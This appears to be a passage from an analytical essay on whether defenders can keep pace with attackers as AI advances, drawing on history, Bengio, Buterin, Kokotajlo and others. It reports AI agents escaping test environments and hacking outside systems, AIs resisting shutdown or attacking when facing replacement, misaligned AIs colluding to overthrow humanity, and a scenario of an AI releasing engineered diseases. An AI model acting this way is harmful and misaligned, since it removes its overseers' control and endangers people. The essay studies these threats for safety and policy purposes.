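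OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access to its tools over six months for essential services and organisations with few resources, Exame reports. The subsidy covers only access, so it will not pay for the technicians who have to install the patches. A US executive order of 2 June set up a clearing house to coordinate finding and fixing flaws, and asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The Cipher Brief notes that giving this early access is voluntary.

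OpenAI would gain customers and influence from many of these measures, which is a reason to examine them carefully but not to reject them. Their main weakness is that a government may need years to pass a law and fund the work, while OpenAI expects the defenders' advantage to be brief.

In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), an Estonian group from government, industry and universities, think that AI has already shifted the economics against defenders, because attacks have become cheaper while defenders still have to act lawfully and reliably. Estonia has dealt with attacks from a much larger adversary since 2007, so they do not assume that the well-meaning side has more resources. They recommend that a country decide in advance which services must never fail, protect those most heavily, and prepare to keep working when an attack on something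 else succeeds.

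## Whether the historical record applies to AI that threatens humanity

An AI system might harm people because somebody told it to, which is misuse, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. History is a much better guide to misuse than to misalignment, because the attackers and defenders in these contests were people until the Hugging Face intrusion. They feared death, needed food and helpers, and usually wanted something left to rule.

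### People who misuse AI

A criminal or a government that attacks with AI is a human aggressor with a new weapon, so most of the reasons defenders have lost still apply. Governments may each wait for somebody else to act, as they did over Ethiopia, and hospitals may install a defence too late. Some of the reasons aggressors hold back also apply. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that the main reason armies have rarely used biological weapons is that a disease can infect the attacker's own side. Even an attacker with a cure could not rely on it once the germ had mutated.

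AI could make secret programmes harder to discover, because it could do the work of people who might talk. Outsiders learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when an insider defected. Suppose 5,000 people in such a programme knew enough to expose it, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance that somebody exposes the programme within 18 years is then

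$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{5000 \times 18} \approx 0.59.$$

If three people and an AI could do the same work, the chance would be about 0.05 per cent. The AI might refuse to help, or the company running it might notice what the AI was doing. Neither protection would work against a group running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

### A weapon with aims of its own

A Spitfire had no aims of its own and could not change sides, but an AI might act against its owner. Altman and LeCun expect good people's AI to protect good people, which assumes that an AI has the same aims as its owner. Bengio thinks nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Engineers design how a system learns rather than specifying its behavior directly, and what it has learned is hard to inspect.

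Some past defenders had this problem with their soldiers, though not with their weapons. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, built up a large force of enslaved soldiers, called mamluks. In 1250, a few months after his death, they killed his heir, ended his dynasty and took over the country. They went on to defend Egypt well, and in 1260 they defeated a Mongol army at Ain Jalut, in Palestine, which kept the Mongols out of Egypt.

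A misaligned AI could also seize a defender's resources, as Germany seized Czechoslovakia's tanks. Suppose the well-meaning side owns 90 per cent of the world's computing power, and one AI model runs on two thirds of that. If the model turns out to be misaligned and gains control of those computers, the well-meaning side is left with 30 per cent of the world's total.

LeCun does not expect AI to turn on its owners. He told TIME that people set an AI's goals, and that the human drive to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species. But an AI may not need such a drive to become dangerous. Whatever its goal is, it will usually get further toward it if nobody turns it off, so Bengio worries that even a harmless goal could lead it to resist being shut down.

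The intrusions of 2026 support this worry to some extent. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke out of their test environments and hacked outside systems within a few months. The Hugging Face agents were apparently interested in their test scores, which is very different from wanting to rule people. A hacking test with reduced safeguards is also poor evidence of how often AI misbehaves in ordinary use, but it is better evidence that an AI can attack a third party without anyone intending it.

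### Police and armies

When LeCun compared good AIs to police and armies, his interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have if anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun answered that many Americans have access to very powerful weapons even though their police have a legal monopoly. The interviewer asked whether that was going well, and LeCun said it was a much bigger danger to Americans than AI.

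LeCun is right that police can keep order without being the only people with weapons. But police usually arrive after the crime, and in the United States they make an arrest in only a little over half of murder cases. Society survives because most murderers kill only one person and none can copy themselves. Armies are a less reassuring comparison, because no police force has power over them. Nearly all the states that Fazal counted as dying violently had armies.

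Police and armies also prevent attacks by making people afraid to try. Suppose an attacker values its present position at $v$, victory at $w$ and defeat at $d$. An attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success, $p$, satisfies

$$p > \frac{v - d}{w - d}.$$

A ruler who values victory at 100, peace at 80 and defeat at 0 will attack only if the chance of winning is above 80 per cent. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month may value peace no more than defeat, so even a tiny chance of success would be enough for it to attack. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), a forum analysis written partly with AI, considers such desperate early attacks plausible. They would be more frequent than a patient AI's attacks but weaker, so people would have a better chance of surviving the first one and learning from it.

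Defensive AI would also have to obey the law. otto.barten and Martin point out that an AI working for a security company could do little outside its clients' own computers. A police AI could act only in its own country and only after somebody broke a law, so it would have no grounds to stop a hostile AI that gained power by legal means, such as persuasion. An army's AI could act abroad, but another government might treat that as an act of war. Meanwhile, the hostile AI could steal money, break into data centres and blackmail people. The defenders would have some advantages, including public trust and the help of the authorities, and governments could change the law.

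### Trust and the ease of destruction

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the researcher Steve Byrnes argues more broadly that good AI may fail to stop bad AI. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all mental work. He argues that destroying things is often easier than protecting them, and that defenders may lack the resources to protect everything. People may also not trust a good AGI enough to let it act, and responsible owners may be reluctant to use it aggressively.

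Trust may be the hardest of these problems to fix, because letting a defensive AI act faster, without waiting for permission, makes misalignment more dangerous. At Sedan, a French general waited all night for permission to counter-attack. An AI that had to wait for human permission could lose a much faster contest in the same way. But people can safely let it act alone only if they know it shares their aims, and they may have no good way to check.

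Byrnes considers some drastic solutions, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or handing defence to a friendly AGI that people could no longer correct. He thinks governments and companies are unlikely to adopt them. Such an AGI would be in the mamluks' position, because nobody could remove it if its makers had misjudged it.

Attackers may also need to win only once. otto.barten and Martin argue that if winning in one domain, such as biology, is enough to take over, then a defence that fails there fails completely. They call this the single domain theorem. It is nearly true by definition, so the question is whether winning in any single domain would be enough. An epidemic that killed most people, for example, would not by itself give an AI working power stations. otto.barten and Martin conclude that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain, and that the danger could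 remain even if developers learned to make AI do what its owners intend.

### Invaders with better technology

Bengio compares a conflict between humanity and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with the European invasions of the Americas. Better technology only partly explains those conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. When he took the Aztec capital two years later, smallpox had already killed many of its people, and most of his army came from local peoples who hated the Aztecs.

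An AI might gain power as Cortés did, by helping one government or company against its rivals. Tlaxcala, his most important ally, received privileges from Spain but spent three centuries under its rule. The Mapuche, in what is now Chile, learned to fight on horseback as the Spanish did, and kept Spain out of much of their land for more than 200 years. People might find it harder to copy an AI's weapons, since these could depend on science they did not understand.

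The argument that attack and defence have stayed roughly balanced for centuries relies on attackers also having to defend themselves. An AI might not need protection from weapons that kill only people. If it poisoned the air, survivors would have to live in sealed buildings, while the AI's computers kept running. Bengio thinks fear of infection has discouraged armies from using biological weapons, but that fear would not restrain an AI.

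This immunity has an important limit, because computers need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and people currently supply all of them. An AI that killed its maintenance workers would soon stop running, so people have some protection until robots can do this work. After that, history offers very little guidance, and it could not include a disaster that killed everyone, since nobody would have survived to record it.

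### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks people can make the world much harder to attack. He wants them to speed up the technologies that favour defence, an approach he calls d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. He set it out in *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen.

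In July 2025 Buterin applied this idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030 and then triggers them, killing most people within hours. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reproduces Buterin's reply and answers it. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the same scenario can cure cancer and ageing by 2029.

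Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick detection of infections by 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by 1.5. Together, these would cut spread by a factor of 18. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 15 others. With these measures, that number would fall to about 0.8, so even measles would die out.

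The calculation assumes that everybody has these defences. Suppose they cover only a share $f$ of the infections that would otherwise happen. Each case of measles then leads to

$$15\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{18}\right)$$

new ones. At 80 per cent coverage this is about 3.7, so measles still spreads fast, and stopping it takes nearly 99 per cent. For a disease in which each person infects only three others, as in early estimates for Covid-19, about 71 per cent would be enough. Buterin's defences could therefore stop many epidemics even with imperfect coverage, but an attacker could choose a very infectious disease.

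His argument does not require a perfect defence. An AI that already has a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. The same condition that makes an AI facing replacement so hard to deter supports his argument here, because $v$ is high.

Buterin is also optimistic about computer security because he expects developers to use AI to find nearly all the dangerous flaws in a program before releasing it. That would put defenders at the favourable end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. His evidence includes a graph of falling error rates based on an AI-generated survey, which is weak support for such an important claim. Against manipulation, he wants everyone to have an AI that is loyal to them and checks what they read. This AI could be slightly less intelligent than the one trying to persuade them.

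Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly AI with similar abilities could prepare these defences in time, but he doubts there would be one. The leading company might have bought its rivals or driven them out of business. Its misaligned AI could then run impressive defence projects while neglecting the few that would stop the AI itself. Buterin largely agrees that such a lead is dangerous, and concludes that people should prevent any one developer from getting so far ahead.

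Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, raised another objection before he had read Buterin's reply. If defensive AI reliably stays ahead, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of delusions that other AI has encouraged, and why did nobody build it beforehand? One missing product is weak evidence, and companies did build spam filters and automatic updates. But Yudkowsky has identified a gap in the optimistic case, because people may be able to build a defence that nobody is willing to pay for.

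### Whether rival AIs would check one another

Altman originally hoped that many AIs would restrain the few that misbehaved. This depends partly on whether a small lead stays small. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader's ability and the others' never changes. If each AI doubles in ability every four months, a leader six months ahead is always $2^{6/4} \approx 2.8$ times as capable.

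When growth itself speeds up, the ratio rises. Suppose an AI's ability is proportional to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of months until it reaches some explosive breakthrough. A rival six months behind has $t + 6$ months to go, so the leader's advantage is

$$\frac{t + 6}{t}.$$

This ratio rises from 1.25 two years before the leader's breakthrough to 2 at six months before it and 7 in the last month. The curve is an illustration, and nobody knows whether AI will follow it. Still, rivals could look safely matched until shortly before one pulls far ahead.

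The researcher Tom Davidson thinks a friendly AI could safely be six months behind, because taking over the world would require factories and machines that take years to build. Kokotajlo thinks six months would probably be too much. He also expects making an AI safe to delay a careful company by more than three months. Alexander makes the same argument about Dr. Good.

Having several AIs helps most if they fail independently. If five AIs each have a 30 per cent chance of being misaligned, and these chances are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is about 0.2 per cent. But developers train their systems in similar ways on similar data. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a shared mistake that makes all five misaligned, the chance that they all are is at least 20 per cent, even if each one's own chance is still 30 per cent.

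Several misaligned AIs might still quarrel, though Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thinks they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asks why none of them would side with people instead. People could offer a reward backed by courts and contracts, whereas AIs planning a coup would have to trust partners who were already lying and breaking the law. If each of ten AIs had an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing the plot, it would have only about an 11 per cent chance of staying secret.

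Finnveden replies that people probably would not make a generous enough offer, and that AIs could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power afterwards. He also thinks people might not be able to tell which AI was telling the truth. Copies of one model are especially unlikely to act independently. Davidson's argument therefore supports having different kinds of AI watch one another and setting up rewards in advance, but it gives little reason to assume that the AIs will watch one another.

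### Four policies

Buterin wants to build defences first. He prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down the wolves, because clean air and secure software protect people from both human attackers and misaligned AI. This addresses the problem of attacks that take few resources, since a good air filter or patched software makes many attacks harder at once. It does not address late adoption, which left hospitals vulnerable to WannaCry. Buterin also favours slowing the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced chips.

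The American government wants to keep its lead. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams. A lead could solve Dr. Good's problem by giving a careful country time to test, but only if it slows down to do so. The American lead in atomic bombs did not produce international control. According to Common Dreams, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in a 2025 study that openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke rivals to sabotage. A lead over China would also not protect Americans from their own misaligned AI.

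Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for companies to slow the improvement of AI. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) summarises his three steps: independent evaluators inside the leading companies, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. These steps would help a careful party respond in time, because evaluators could detect trouble sooner, standards agreed beforehand could speed up decisions, and slower progress would give anyone who cheated less chance of a sudden advantage.

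Amodei's plan is weakest against companies and governments that do not join, because it would be easier for them to catch up while their rivals hold back. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him, but Trump rejected new controls. Ferguson was suspicious of how suddenly nearly everyone agreed. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but does not want it to become an excuse for protecting American laboratories' dominance or worsening the rivalry with China.

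In June, Ferguson (2026) proposed in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* a détente between China and the United States based on AI arms control. He describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and thinks that easing the race between superpowers would reduce the pressure on companies to behave ruthlessly. An agreement would address each country's reluctance to show restraint alone. It could also cover misaligned AI, which threatens both countries. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* goes further and calls for a complete ban.

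Both kinds of treaty would need inspection, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. Bengio admits that software is easy to change and hide, but training the most advanced AI takes special chips that very few companies can make. Governments could track these chips, or require them to be built to run only approved programs. Such controls would resemble those on uranium after 1945, which slowed the Soviet bomb without preventing it. They could fail if training became much cheaper, and they would not stop anyone from using a stolen finished model.

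Garton Ash's *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (Irish Times, 2026) argues that governments should try to regulate AI but will probably fail. He fears that even an AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would not unite them. The bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to speed up work on his own bomb, and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Sammy Martin has compared how three AI strategies could go wrong. Cooperation may be too weak if attacking is much easier than defending. A failed global moratorium could give the lead to the most reckless developers. A race for strategic advantage could start a world war or produce misaligned AI sooner. He thinks racing makes more sense if aligning AI is fairly easy, but nobody can yet tell whether it is.
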